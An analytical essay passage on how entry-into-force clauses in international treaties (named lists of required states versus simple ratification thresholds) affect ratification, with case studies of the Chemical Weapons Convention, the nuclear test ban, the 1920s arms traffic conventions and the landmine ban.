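Laboratory games avoid the problem of comparing unlike treaties because the experimenter can change only the rule. The theory they test predicts low participation in agreements without such rules. In the models that Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, typically only two or three countries join unless they have an extra incentive. Those models assume that the remaining members carry on when one leaves. A participation condition removes that assumption, as in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, where the countries set the condition themselves.

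Economists have tested a version of this on groups of volunteers. Each group first voted on how many members an agreement would need, and the most popular number won. The players then decided one at a time whether to join, knowing what earlier players had chosen. They did not know their place in the order when they voted. They were anonymous, and the experimenters kept changing the groups so that nobody could build a reputation.

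In theory, the players should vote for the size that gives the group the largest total gain, and an agreement of that size should then form. The mechanism was highly effective where the group needed everyone to join.

The results were much worse when the group gained most from an agreement among only some of its members. Players often blocked agreements that would have made them money, probably because they disliked working for the benefit of players who did nothing.

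Suppose five people play, and only three need to contribute. Each of the three contributions gives every player 1 and costs the contributor 2.5, and further contributions add nothing. The three members end up with 0.5 each, and the two outsiders with 3 each. Someone who cares only about money will join, since 0.5 is better than nothing.

If a player also dislikes being behind, economists usually subtract from the player's payoff a weight *α* times the average amount by which the others are ahead. Two of the other four players are ahead by 2.5, so the average across the four is 1.25 and joining is worth 0.5 − 1.25*α*. A player with *α* above 0.4 will refuse. The cut-off in the actual experiment was a little higher, at about 0.58. Earlier research had estimated that at least 40% of people had an *α* above 0.5, so enough players could have cared about fairness to block many agreements.

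Governments may react in the same way. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. Letting a treaty take effect without some important states removes their veto, but legislators elsewhere can see which states are free-riding.

Other experimenters compared a rule requiring everyone to join with a rule requiring only part of the group. They also tried a two-step rule, which first required everyone to join and, if that failed, required only part of the group. The weaker rules did not produce more agreements than the strict one. This is a problem for critics of the test ban treaty, because the two-step rule resembles Ramaker's plan of June 1996.

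The experiments do not show that his plan would have failed. They were designed to study free riders, who want the benefit without contributing. In these games, a player who refuses when the group needs everyone gives up a gain. India's reasons for staying out probably outweighed any share of the treaty's benefits. The experiments support requiring everyone to join when everyone would be better off inside, but they are of little use to negotiators when one government would not.

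### When one ratification leads to another

Requiring named states to ratify is less of an obstacle if one state's ratification leads others to ratify. *The Power of One Country to Influence Treaty Ratification* (Cranmer, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) uses a statistical model to predict how other countries will respond when a particular country ratifies. *Study shows how nations follow others in ratifying agreements*, from the Mershon Center, a security studies centre at Ohio State University, reports that this influence extends beyond close allies and could even help bring in rivals.

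That would fit what Johnson heard about the test ban treaty, with China waiting for the United States and India waiting for both. But it is hard to prove influence from the order in which states ratify. Two governments may act in the same month because one persuaded the other, or because both had a summit coming up.

Powerful states can also discourage others from ratifying a treaty. The European Union promoted the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which regulates trade in genetically modified organisms, while the United States opposed its approach. Schneider and Urpelainen (2013), in *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification*, expected the Europeans to encourage other countries to ratify and the Americans to discourage them. They found that countries' decisions depended on their ties to the two sides and how much they relied on each. The protocol needed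 ratification by any fifty states, and it took effect in 2003 without the United States. Some ratifications that seem to result from a participation condition may instead result from a powerful sponsor's influence.

Protecting early ratifiers can also make it harder to persuade others to follow them. When a treaty needs only a set number of ratifications, a state that ratifies may soon be bound, which shows its rivals that it is prepared to accept the limits. Ratification is weaker evidence of this when a long list of named states must ratify, because a state can do so while expecting the treaty never to take effect. Britain, France and Russia had all ratified the test ban treaty by the middle of 2000, and neither the United States nor China followed. The clause that made ratification safe for the first three may also have made it less convincing to the other two. This effect could cancel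 much of the benefit of reassurance, but none of the ratification studies measures it.

### Governments have to get treaties approved at home

Laboratory players can join on their own, but a president who wants to ratify a treaty usually needs other people's votes. In *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, Spilker and Koubi studied 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. States were less likely to ratify if the treaty imposed hard obligations or if their constitutions required a supermajority to approve it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no explanation in the design of arms control agreements and also suspect domestic politics, but they base that suspicion on earlier research and individual cases.

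Participation conditions could help a government win those votes. Diallo cites Johnson's finding that officials often consider the entry-into-force condition when they debate whether a treaty is worth joining. A minister can promise parliament that the country will not be bound before its rivals. That promise reassures only people who object to being bound alone. In 1999 American senators knew that the test ban could not take effect without Russia and China. Many of the treaty's opponents worried instead about detecting secret tests and keeping old American warheads reliable, which the clause did not address.

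Governments can be slow to ratify a treaty even when they have no fear of being bound alone, as treaties between two states show. Such a treaty normally starts only when both have ratified, so it works like a list of two required states, and neither can be bound before the other. Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, study the domestic side of this delay for bilateral investment treaties.

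### How to test a named list

The ILO's maritime conventions may be the best existing material for a direct test. ITCILO, the ILO's training centre, discusses eighteen that have special conditions for entry into force. Twelve of these count only ratifications from a list of members, and the other six do not. The same organisation adopted all eighteen for the same industry, which removes some of the differences that spoil comparisons between, say, a climate treaty and a human rights treaty.

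A researcher could record, for each country and year, whether the country was on the list, whether its main shipping competitors had ratified, and whether ratifying would have bound it at once. If lists reassure governments, countries with a strong competitor on the list should have ratified sooner under the twelve conventions than under the six. Countries without one should have ratified at about the same speed under both. The test would be limited because there are only eighteen conventions and these lists require only some of their members to ratify.

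Studies also have to measure whether the decisive states join and how long their absence delays the treaty. If 35 listed states ratified quickly and the other nine never did, the average would look excellent even though the treaty would not be in force. Studies should also include negotiations that collapsed over the clause, since these leave no ratifications to count.

Researchers would need to know why a state stayed out, and its public statements may not help much. In *The Limits of Information Revelation in Multilateral Negotiations*, Cope and Morrow model treaty negotiations formally and find that states will reveal which trade-offs they prefer but not the minimum they need to ratify. Negotiators therefore cannot always tell a state that needs a concession from one that would merely like it. Later conduct is better evidence, because a state that ratifies without a concession it asked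 for did not need it.

A laboratory test would be cheaper and could use the five-state example from earlier. Four players would each have a cost of 3. The fifth would have a cost of either 4 or 6, and only that player would know which. Half the groups would play under a rule that requires all five players to join, and half under a rule that requires any four. The experimenters could also simulate parliamentary approval by making each player win a vote among several other people before joining.

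In the totals worked out earlier, the rule of any four yields 8 whatever the fifth player's cost. The list yields 9 when that cost is 4, and 0 when it is 6 and nobody pays the fifth player to join. Let *p* be the chance that the cost is 6. Without payment, the list averages 9(1 − *p*), which beats 8 only if *p* is below one ninth. If the others always pay a player with a cost of 6 to join, the total in that case is 7, and the list is better as long as *p* is below one half. Real treaties will have other numbers, but the case for a list will still depend on how likely a named state is to truly prefer staying out, and on whether the others can afford to pay it to join.

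## Whether decisive states can block a treaty that does not name them

A sceptic might say that naming required states in a treaty makes little difference. On this view, the United States and China can hold up a test ban because they are important, and their rivals would wait for them to ratify whether or not the treaty named them.

The test ban treaty gives this view some support. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010) describes the same pattern Johnson heard about, in which China was waiting for the United States and Pakistan was waiting for India. It adds that Egypt had tied its approval to a wider peace in the Middle East. None of these positions depends on the treaty's list of required states, so a treaty without such a list might have faced them too.

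But waiting stops a treaty only if enough states do it. Suppose *n* states could ratify, any *k* of them are enough, one important state refuses, and *w* others wait for it. The treaty can still start as long as

*n* − 1 − *w* ≥ *k*.

If a treaty requires every named state to ratify, a single refusal among them blocks it even if no other state holds back. If 160 states could ratify and any 65 are enough, a refusal blocks the treaty only if at least 95 other states also hold back. Anyone who argues that a decisive state can block this second kind of treaty therefore has to show that its refusal would lead many others to wait, as happened with the arms trade between the wars.

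### Arms makers that waited for one another

In September 1919 the main victors of the First World War signed a convention at Saint-Germain to control arms exports. In December 1920 the Assembly of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, urged the signatories to ratify the convention without delay. The US State Department's Office of the Historian has published the resolution.

The United States had signed the convention, but the government never sent it to the Senate, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to President Harding*. A note published by the same office shows that when the League asked whether the United States would ratify, the government answered that it could not approve the terms or give any assurance. Other large producers were unwilling to give up sales that American companies could then take, and the convention failed.

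Governments tried again in Geneva in 1925. Article 41 of the new convention, reproduced in the Qatar Digital Library's *Arms Traffic Convention*, named no state and provided that the treaty would take effect four months after any fourteen ratifications. Britain nevertheless decided not to ratify unless the other arms-producing countries were ready to do so at the same time. According to Hansard (1926), it put this to eleven governments, including those of the United States, Germany, France and Japan, and their replies offered no immediate prospect of simultaneous ratification.

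Britain later ratified on a condition. Its ratification would count only when a list of other countries had ratified, among them Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Italy and Japan, as a minister explained in Hansard. Others did the same. The foreign secretary's answer in Hansard (1931) gives the position in February of that year:

| How they joined | Governments |
|---|---|
| Without conditions | China, Egypt, Liberia, Netherlands, Spain, Venezuela |
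| With two articles suspended | Poland |
| Only once certain other powers had ratified | Australia, Britain, Denmark, France, Sweden |

The convention's text required fourteen governments to join without naming any, and the producers added their own lists of required states. Twelve governments had joined, but five of them did not yet count toward the fourteen, and the convention never took effect.

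This is good evidence for the sceptic's view, but some producers did not wait. The Netherlands and Spain, two of the eleven governments Britain had approached, ratified without conditions.

The ILO's first convention, also from 1919, raised the same fear but had a different result. It limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week, so a country that adopted it risked losing business to competitors with longer hours. Any two ratifications were enough for the convention to take effect, which it did in 1921. France ratified in 1927 on condition that Britain and Germany ratify too. Neither ever did, so the convention never bound France. Austria, Italy and Latvia also attached conditions. Belgium faced competition from the same large neighbours but ratified unconditionally in 1926.

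France made its ratification conditional on Britain and Germany ratifying too. They could therefore keep France out, but they could not stop the convention from binding Belgium. If the convention itself had required ratification by Britain and Germany, it would not have bound any country. The conditional ratification gave France the protection it wanted without making every other country wait.

### Sixty-five ratifications and a fixed date

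The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Only the United States and Russia openly admitted to having stockpiles, and Russia's came to about 40,000 tons. These two states therefore had the best chance of delaying the treaty for everyone else.

The Chemical Weapons Convention did not name the United States or Russia as states that had to ratify it. Under the text in the State Department's *Article XXI Entry into Force*, it would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, whichever states had ratified, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. By mid-September 1996, 63 states had ratified. *From Trigger Point to Entry into Force*, an editorial in the Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin that month, noted that they included nearly all the large chemical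 producers apart from the United States and Russia. Companies in the ratifying states would have to accept international inspections, possibly before their American competitors did.

The states that ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention before the United States and Russia took less risk than it might seem. Most of them had no chemical weapons to give up, and the US Congress had ordered the destruction of the American stockpile in 1985, whatever other countries did. A treaty that requires states to give up weapons they rely on while a rival keeps its own would be a harder test. Still, the convention needed only 65 ratifications to take effect, so at least 96 of the 160 states that had signed would have had to stay out to block it.

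Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, which set the Chemical Weapons Convention's entry into force for 29 April 1997, and the United States and Russia could no longer stop it. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) reports that American officials quickly used this to press the Senate. Nicholas Burns, the State Department's spokesman, said on 4 November that prompt ratification would assure the United States a seat on the 41-member Executive Council, but that if it ratified late, it would have to live with decisions made without it. John Holum, head of the government's arms control agency, warned the same day that allies would have to restrict trade in American chemicals, which could cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

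Ratifications also came faster everywhere. The first 65 had taken more than 45 months, about 1.4 a month. Another 22 followed before the treaty took effect, about 3.7 a month. The editorial of September 1996 had named China, Iran and Pakistan as signatories whose absence mattered for international security. China ratified in April 1997, and Iran and Pakistan had joined by early November. Governments may have had other reasons to act that year, but the cluster of ratifications before the deadline fits the officials' argument that late members would lose out.

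### What the deadline did in Washington

The Clinton administration sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993, when Democrats still had a majority, but made little effort to get it approved. Republicans took control after the 1994 elections. In June 1996 the Senate agreed to vote on the convention by mid-September, but on 11 September Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, sent his former Senate colleagues a letter criticising it. The White House withdrew the convention the next day rather than risk defeat.

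Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997), in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe what followed Hungary's ratification. All three worked at the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, and two had spent months answering senators' questions and coordinating groups that supported the treaty. They conclude that only a fixed date for the treaty to take effect, with or without the United States, got the White House's attention and prompted the Senate to consent.

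*U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* (Parachini, 1997) reports that, even with the date set, officials postponed the meeting to approve a campaign plan four times before holding it in mid-December. Madeleine Albright, the new secretary of state, then made the treaty one of her two main priorities in Congress. She travelled to Texas, where James Baker, a Republican former secretary of state, endorsed it, and to North Carolina to appear with Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who was holding it up. The Senate consented by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, and the United States ratified the next day, four days before the treaty took effect.

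Opponents disputed that there was any deadline. Spring (1997) called the deadline artificial in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. One senator told his colleagues that the United States could join in June, July or August if it wanted to (Congressional Record). He was right about the law, since a state that ratified late would become a member thirty days later. Supporters such as Senator Carl Levin replied that the country needed to join as an original party (Congressional Record). The two sides disagreed about how much joining late would harm the United States, but both treated the date as pressure to vote.

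The deadline explains the timing of the Senate's vote in April 1997 better than the result. The September 1996 editorial judged that well over two thirds of senators had supported the treaty before Dole's letter. By spring the election was over, so Republicans no longer had to worry about handing Clinton a victory during a campaign. Parachini reports that supporters still counted 15 to 20 Republicans as undecided until Dole changed his mind and endorsed the treaty. Many were also waiting for Majority Leader Trent Lott, who declared his support only on the last day. Retired generals and the chemical industry had also lobbied for the treaty. The deadline forced the administration to organise this support and made it harder for Helms to keep the treaty in his committee.

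The approaching date also helped those who wanted something in return for ratification. Krepon and colleagues called it a "double-edged sword" because it made the White House readier to deal. Helms let the treaty out of committee after the administration agreed to move independent foreign policy agencies into the State Department, which he had long wanted. The Senate added 28 agreed conditions. One requires the president to certify that no samples taken during an inspection will leave the United States, and Krepon and colleagues expected China, Russia and Iran to copy it. Senators could still demand concessions from their own president, even though the numerical threshold had kept any foreign government from demanding them in exchange for its ratification.

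### Russia came in late

The Russian parliament let the same deadline pass. In *Senate Action on Chemical Treaty Puts Pressure on Russian Duma*, the Jamestown Foundation expected the American vote to push the lower house, the Duma, towards ratification. The day after the Senate voted, the Duma postponed its own vote until later in the year, citing the country's economic difficulties (RFE/RL, 1997). Destroying the Russian stockpile would cost an estimated 3.3 billion dollars.

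The treaty took effect without Russia, which then faced the disadvantages that American officials had described. The Arms Control Association's *Russia and Iran Join CWC; Membership Total Reaches 104* records that no Russians worked as inspectors or staff during the first six months. Russia also had to wait until the May 1998 elections for a seat on the Executive Council, unless another eastern European state gave up its seat.

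In a message to the Duma circulated by the OPCW, the convention's organisation, Russia's president pointed out that a hundred countries had already joined, including the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Duma approved the treaty by 288 votes to 75 on 31 October 1997, and Russia ratified it on 5 November, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Ratifies CWC* (1997). The members were due to meet from 1 to 5 December to discuss, among other things, how much each state should pay for inspections on its own territory. In a statement in Disarmament Diplomacy, Russia said it intended to take a most active part because the decisions would affect its economic interests. Its membership began thirty days after ratification, on 5 December, the last day of the meeting.

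Foreign money for destroying the weapons probably mattered too, and Yeltsin's government had always supported the treaty, so Russia is not an example of an opponent won over by a ratification threshold. Its case does count against the claim that a treaty of this kind cannot take effect until its most important members are ready. The convention took effect without Russia, one of the two declared possessors, which joined about six months later.

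Other treaties have done much less to draw governments in. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took effect in 1994 after sixty ratifications, and thirty years later the United States was still not a party. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines took effect in 1999 after forty ratifications, without the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan, and none of them has joined. A start date puts pressure on a government only if staying out harms its interests. The chemical treaty created that harm by restricting trade with countries outside it, which the American chemical industry could point out to senators.

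### The Senate and the test ban in 1999

Clinton's next big arms treaty, the test ban treaty, came before much the same Senate, with Republicans still in the majority, Lott still leading them and Helms still chairing the committee. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, but it needed 67 votes. The Council on Foreign Relations counts it as one of only 22 treaties the Senate has defeated on the floor.

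Two years earlier, Parachini had compared the two treaties and found that the lack of a deadline was one of four disadvantages for the test ban. Because the treaty depended on 44 named states, several of which had not signed, senators would have no date by which they had to act. He predicted that opponents would refuse to decide until they knew whether the treaty would ever take effect. The closest thing to a deadline was September 1998, the earliest the treaty could take effect, two years after it opened for signature. The administration planned to call for a vote by 1998, but that September passed without one, and the Senate faced no consequences.

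The other three disadvantages make it hard to blame the clause for the defeat. Republican presidents had negotiated the chemical treaty, whereas the first Bush administration had opposed an end to nuclear testing and the party's 1996 platform rejected a test ban. Lott and the three relevant committee chairmen had all voted against stopping tests, as had Richard Lugar and John McCain, two of the chemical treaty's Republican champions. No industry stood to lose money if the United States stayed out of the test ban. The treaty was 19 votes short, and its opponents worried about cheating and the reliability of old warheads, so it would probably have lost even with a deadline.

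The clause mattered more for what happened after the defeat. In September 1996 the White House withdrew the chemical treaty to avoid losing a vote, but the approaching start date brought it back to the Senate within eight months. Helms kept the test ban in committee for two years until Lott offered a vote in 1999, at less than two weeks' notice. Clinton saw that he would lose and asked for a postponement, but the vote went ahead. Since then no date in the treaty has forced a president or majority leader to take it up again, and the Senate has not voted on it again.

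### When the test ban would have started

The Arms Control Association lists the date on which each state ratified the test ban treaty. One can use those dates and the treaty's 180-day waiting period to calculate when the ban would have taken effect under some of the clauses that negotiators considered, assuming each state would still have ratified on the same date. The list has no date for Russia because Russia later withdrew its ratification, so the calculation uses 30 June 2000.

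| Rule for entry into force | Condition met | Treaty takes effect | Nuclear-armed states bound at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 40 states | 15 July 1999 | January 2000 | Britain, France |
| Any 65 states | 20 September 2000 | March 2001 | Britain, France, Russia |
| Three quarters of the listed states (33 of 44) | 28 September 2004 | March 2005 | Britain, France, Russia |
| Forty states, including the five recognised nuclear powers | Never | Not in force | None |
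| All 44 listed states | Never | Not in force | None |

The chemical treaty required 65 ratifications, the same number that Ghose, India's ambassador, proposed in August 1996. Ramaker's June 1996 plan, which fell back to 75 ratifications after five years, would have given a similar result. Uganda became the 75th state to ratify the test ban treaty on 14 March 2001. If the five years ran from the day the treaty opened for signature, Ramaker's condition would have been met that September, unless a ratifying state had first called for a conference.

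Under the rule of forty states, the Senate's vote on 13 October 1999 would have fallen exactly halfway through the 180-day countdown. Senators would have known that the ban was about to start without the United States, but also that it imposed no trade restrictions on outsiders. The countdown therefore probably would not have won the administration the 19 more votes it needed, but it would have given Clinton a reason to return to the Senate before January.

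The shorter list that Washington preferred would have removed India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt and Iran as obstacles, but the treaty still would not have taken effect, because the United States and China have not ratified it. The waiver that American diplomats suggested would also have failed, because the states using it had to include all five nuclear powers. Even so, a treaty that named only those five would have been much closer to taking effect. If China was ready to follow the United States, the Senate could then have brought the ban into force almost by itself at any time between 2000, when Russia ratified, and 2023, when Russia withdrew its ratification.

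Requiring ratification by a percentage of the listed states works only if the percentage is low. At most 36 of the 44 have ever ratified at the same time, a total reached when Indonesia ratified in February 2012. An 80% rule would therefore have delayed the treaty until that August, and the 95% rule that American diplomats once suggested would have kept it from ever taking effect. Even the three-quarters rule would have failed if four of the 36 had stayed out.

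### How far to trust these dates

The calculation assumes that states would have behaved the same way under a different clause, and some would not have. China, Russia and Britain had insisted on a strict list, so a treaty with a simple threshold might never have been signed. Governments that ratified because the ban would bind them only if it also bound others might have waited. Other governments might have hurried to ratify, as some did in the last months before the chemical weapons treaty took effect.

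The first of these changes in ratification would not have moved the dates for the simple thresholds by much. If none of the 44 listed states had ratified, the states outside the list would still have supplied 40 ratifications by 23 February 2001 and 65 by 27 September 2002. Under the rule of 65, the ban would have taken effect only two years later without any of the listed countries with nuclear reactors, including Japan, Germany and Canada as well as the nuclear powers. The sceptic would be right about entry into force only if many countries with no nuclear programme had also waited. The NPT already bound most of them, so they had little to fear from ratifying first.

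The last column of the table is much less certain. Britain and France ratified in April 1998, when only a handful of other states had. Under a threshold of forty, they would have been accepting limits that might soon bind them but not the United States, Russia or China. Russia's ratification is the most doubtful. It came in mid-2000, months after the US Senate had rejected the treaty, and carried no risk under the actual clause. Under a threshold of 65, the treaty would have needed only a few more ratifications to take effect without the United States. Russia might well have attached a condition, as Britain did to the arms convention, or waited.

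## Whether a treaty in force without key states is better than one that waits

Under a threshold of 65 ratifications, the test ban might have taken effect in 2001 with two or three nuclear powers bound and the others free to test. Whether that would have been better than waiting depends on what the treaty already does without being in force and what its members could have added by starting without the others. The treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons are useful comparisons because both took effect without the states that had the most to give up.

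### What the test ban does while it waits

The commission that prepares for the treaty has become a working international organisation. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 325 staff. Some of the commission's monitoring stations are in countries that have not ratified. In 2025 it certified a new station in China and renewed its approval of one in the United States. All signatories can use the data, whether or not they have ratified.

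The network also works better than its designers expected. They meant it to detect explosions equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, but it can now identify those of about 500 tons, roughly 3% of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), it detected all six North Korean tests.

Meanwhile, states have almost stopped testing nuclear weapons. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before the treaty opened for signature. In the thirty years since, they have announced fewer than a dozen, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed. In a General Assembly debate on 31 August, transcribed in the United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (2026), the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, called this decline the true measure of the treaty's impact.

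The end of the Cold War had reduced nuclear testing before the Geneva talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began, so the treaty did not cause that decline. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, and China conducted the world's only test in 1993. The treaty more plausibly contributed to what happened afterwards. France and China ended their last series of tests in 1996, and no signatory has openly tested since.

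The five recognised nuclear powers have also partly treated the test ban as law. In September 2016 they declared that any nuclear test explosion would defeat the CTBT's object and purpose, and the UN Security Council recognised their statement in Resolution 2310. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) interprets the statement as public confirmation of a duty that signatories already had.

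### What it cannot do

Floyd reminded the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that monitoring is only one of four parts of the treaty's verification system. The others are confidence-building measures, consultations to clear up doubts, and on-site inspections. None of these can formally begin until the treaty is in force. Signatories cannot yet request inspections, but they still practise for them, and they chose Namibia to host a large field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014.

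The dispute over China's alleged test in June 2020 shows what is missing. American officials say a station in Kazakhstan recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, and that China muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The commission's network picked up two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. Floyd said the data alone could not establish their cause because both were far below 500 tons. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, adds that the passage of time makes the dispute harder to settle.

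The treaty also gives its supporters no body that can rule on an accusation or penalise a violator, so they can only issue declarations. Their *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), prepared for the September 2025 Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT, acknowledges that national moratoria lack the treaty's "permanent and legally binding effect". A government sets its own moratorium and can drop it without breaking any promise to other states.

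### The strain since 2023

When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, its officials said they were ready to test if the United States did. Russia kept its national laws for carrying out the treaty, according to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026). In October 2025, President Trump instructed the Department of Defense to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with China and Russia. It was unclear at first whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights.

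President Putin responded by ordering officials to draft proposals for a possible Russian test, according to NukeWatch's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Newsday (2026) reported that a Russian deputy foreign minister said Russia would test only if Washington did so first. That autumn the United States was the only country to vote against the yearly UN resolution on the treaty in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, explaining that it was not pursuing ratification.

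In the August 2026 debate, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that even considering a return to nuclear testing was dangerous. No government had openly resumed testing by then. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in September that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards a nuclear explosion that year, though he believed it was still exploring its options.

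Restraint on testing has survived so far, but it depends on what each of three governments thinks the other two are doing. The parts of the treaty that have not taken effect were meant for this situation, because inspections could show whether an accusation was true before another state used it as a reason to test.

Money is a more immediate problem. The signatories froze the commission's 2026 budget at the previous year's level, with no allowance for inflation. By the end of 2025 they had paid 84.3% of that year's dollar dues, down from 95.4% a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full. The European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026) warned about the upkeep of the monitoring network and asked the staff for contingency plans in case dues remained unpaid.

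A treaty in force can have the same shortages, so the treaty's uncertain status may not be their cause. In November 2026, the organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organisation might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

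### What the ratifying states could have gained by starting alone

If the test ban had taken effect in 2001 without the United States and China, its members could have requested inspections on one another's territory or in places outside any state's control, such as the high seas. Nearly all of them had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so there would have been little to find on their territory. Inspections are the most valuable part of the treaty not yet in operation, but members still could not have used them where states most wanted them, such as at China's Lop Nur test site.

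Bringing the treaty into force without key states could even have done some damage. Entry into force replaces the preparatory commission with a permanent organisation, and only states that have ratified can be members. The United States and China belong to the commission as signatories, host stations for its network and together owe roughly two fifths of its dues. Without special arrangements, the members would have had to run a worldwide network with much less money and perhaps fewer stations.

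The present arrangement gives the holdouts little reason to ratify. American and Chinese officials already receive the test ban's monitoring data and help run its commission. At the September 2025 conference, Germany called the monitoring network a "smoke detector" and argued that its earthquake and tsunami warnings help even countries that have not signed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. The chemical weapons treaty put pressure on latecomers by excluding them from decisions and restricting their trade. A test ban in force could also have excluded holdouts from decisions, but there was no trade for it to restrict.

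Early entry into force would also have turned Britain's and France's testing moratoria into treaty obligations. That would have been a gain, although neither country seemed likely to test again.

The nuclear powers could address some of their doubts about one another before the treaty enters into force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's permitted weapons experiments and confirm that none produced a nuclear chain reaction. An arrangement among those three would do more to settle the current accusations than a treaty in force among everyone else.

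### Landmines: a treaty that started without the main powers

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, keep or sell anti-personnel mines. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and countries such as Mozambique have cleared their known minefields. Farmers in Mozambique are safer on cleared land whatever Russia or the United States does with its own mines.

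The evidence that the treaty changed the conduct of states outside it is mixed. Open trade in antipersonnel mines has almost ended, and India, Israel, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea, all outside the treaty, have banned or suspended exports. But part of the change came before the 1997 convention, since the United States stopped its exports in 1992. Chinese officials put their stockpile at under five million mines in 2014, compared with an earlier outside estimate of 110 million, but that estimate may have been wrong.

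American policy on using anti-personnel mines has depended more on the president than on the Mine Ban Treaty. Barack Obama promised in 2014 not to use them outside the Korean peninsula, Donald Trump cancelled the promise in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. But in November 2024 Biden approved sending such mines to Ukraine, which had promised as a member of the treaty not to accept them.

The ban on landmines had the least effect on states that expected a serious war. India and Pakistan laid mines along their border during the crisis of 2001–02, and Russia has laid them on a vast scale in Ukraine since 2022. Campaigners counted more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, fewer than 3,500 in 2013, and more than 6,000 in 2024. New wars explain much of the rise, but the earlier fall was also due in large part to old wars ending.

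Russia's invasion of Ukraine then led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to leave. They gave notice in the summer of 2025, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Their governments argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use against them. Finland was able to leave the ban within six months, but it had already destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, while Russia kept an estimated 26 million.

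Ukraine could not leave the Ottawa Convention on landmines while at war, because a member that is fighting when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the fighting ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead, and several other members objected that the text does not allow this.

Early ratifiers can therefore be left exposed, as defenders of named lists fear. But the five had all joined after the convention took effect, knowing Russia was outside it. They changed their minds when they came to fear an attack. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay. If the convention had required Russia's ratification, the five would have kept their mines, but the convention would not have bound any of the countries that cleared minefields and destroyed stockpiles under it. Some would probably have done so anyway, with foreign aid, but surely not all.

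### A ban on nuclear weapons without nuclear powers

Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons decided from the start to go ahead without the nuclear-armed states. IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026) describes how campaigners divided up the world's delegations and lobbied each one before a UN committee voted on 27 October 2016 to hold talks in 2017. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in those talks. The treaty took effect in January 2021.

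None of the nine nuclear-armed states has disarmed since the treaty took effect. By outside estimates, China's stockpile grew from about 350 warheads to about 600 in the four years that followed. Some banks and pension funds cited the treaty when they stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. Germany and Norway, which rely on American nuclear protection through NATO, sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's members. In 2020 the US government wrote to states that had ratified and urged them to withdraw, so it apparently expected the treaty to have some influence. These are signs of political pressure but weak evidence that the nuclear powers changed their conduct.

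The treaty also offers limited evidence of what a test ban without key states would achieve, because it forbids its seventy or so members to test nuclear weapons. Nearly all of them had already given up that option under the NPT. The new ban has done nothing to settle the argument over Lop Nur or to dissuade Washington and Moscow from threatening to test. Supporters can reply that the treaty aims to make nuclear weapons unacceptable over decades, as earlier treaties helped to do for chemical and biological weapons, and that five years is too short to judge that.

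### Total effort and the weakest contributor

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts cross-border problems by how states' efforts combine. For some, the result depends on total effort, so each state's contribution counts whatever the others do. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the usual example. For others, the result depends on the weakest contributor. To wipe out smallpox, health workers had to stop it in every country, because one remaining outbreak could have spread the disease again.

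In the five-state example from earlier, four states each bear a cost of 3 if they comply, and the fifth stays outside. In the original version, each state that complies gives every state a benefit of 1. In the weakest-contributor version, every state gets a benefit of 5 if all five comply and no benefit otherwise. If the treaty waits, all five states get 0.

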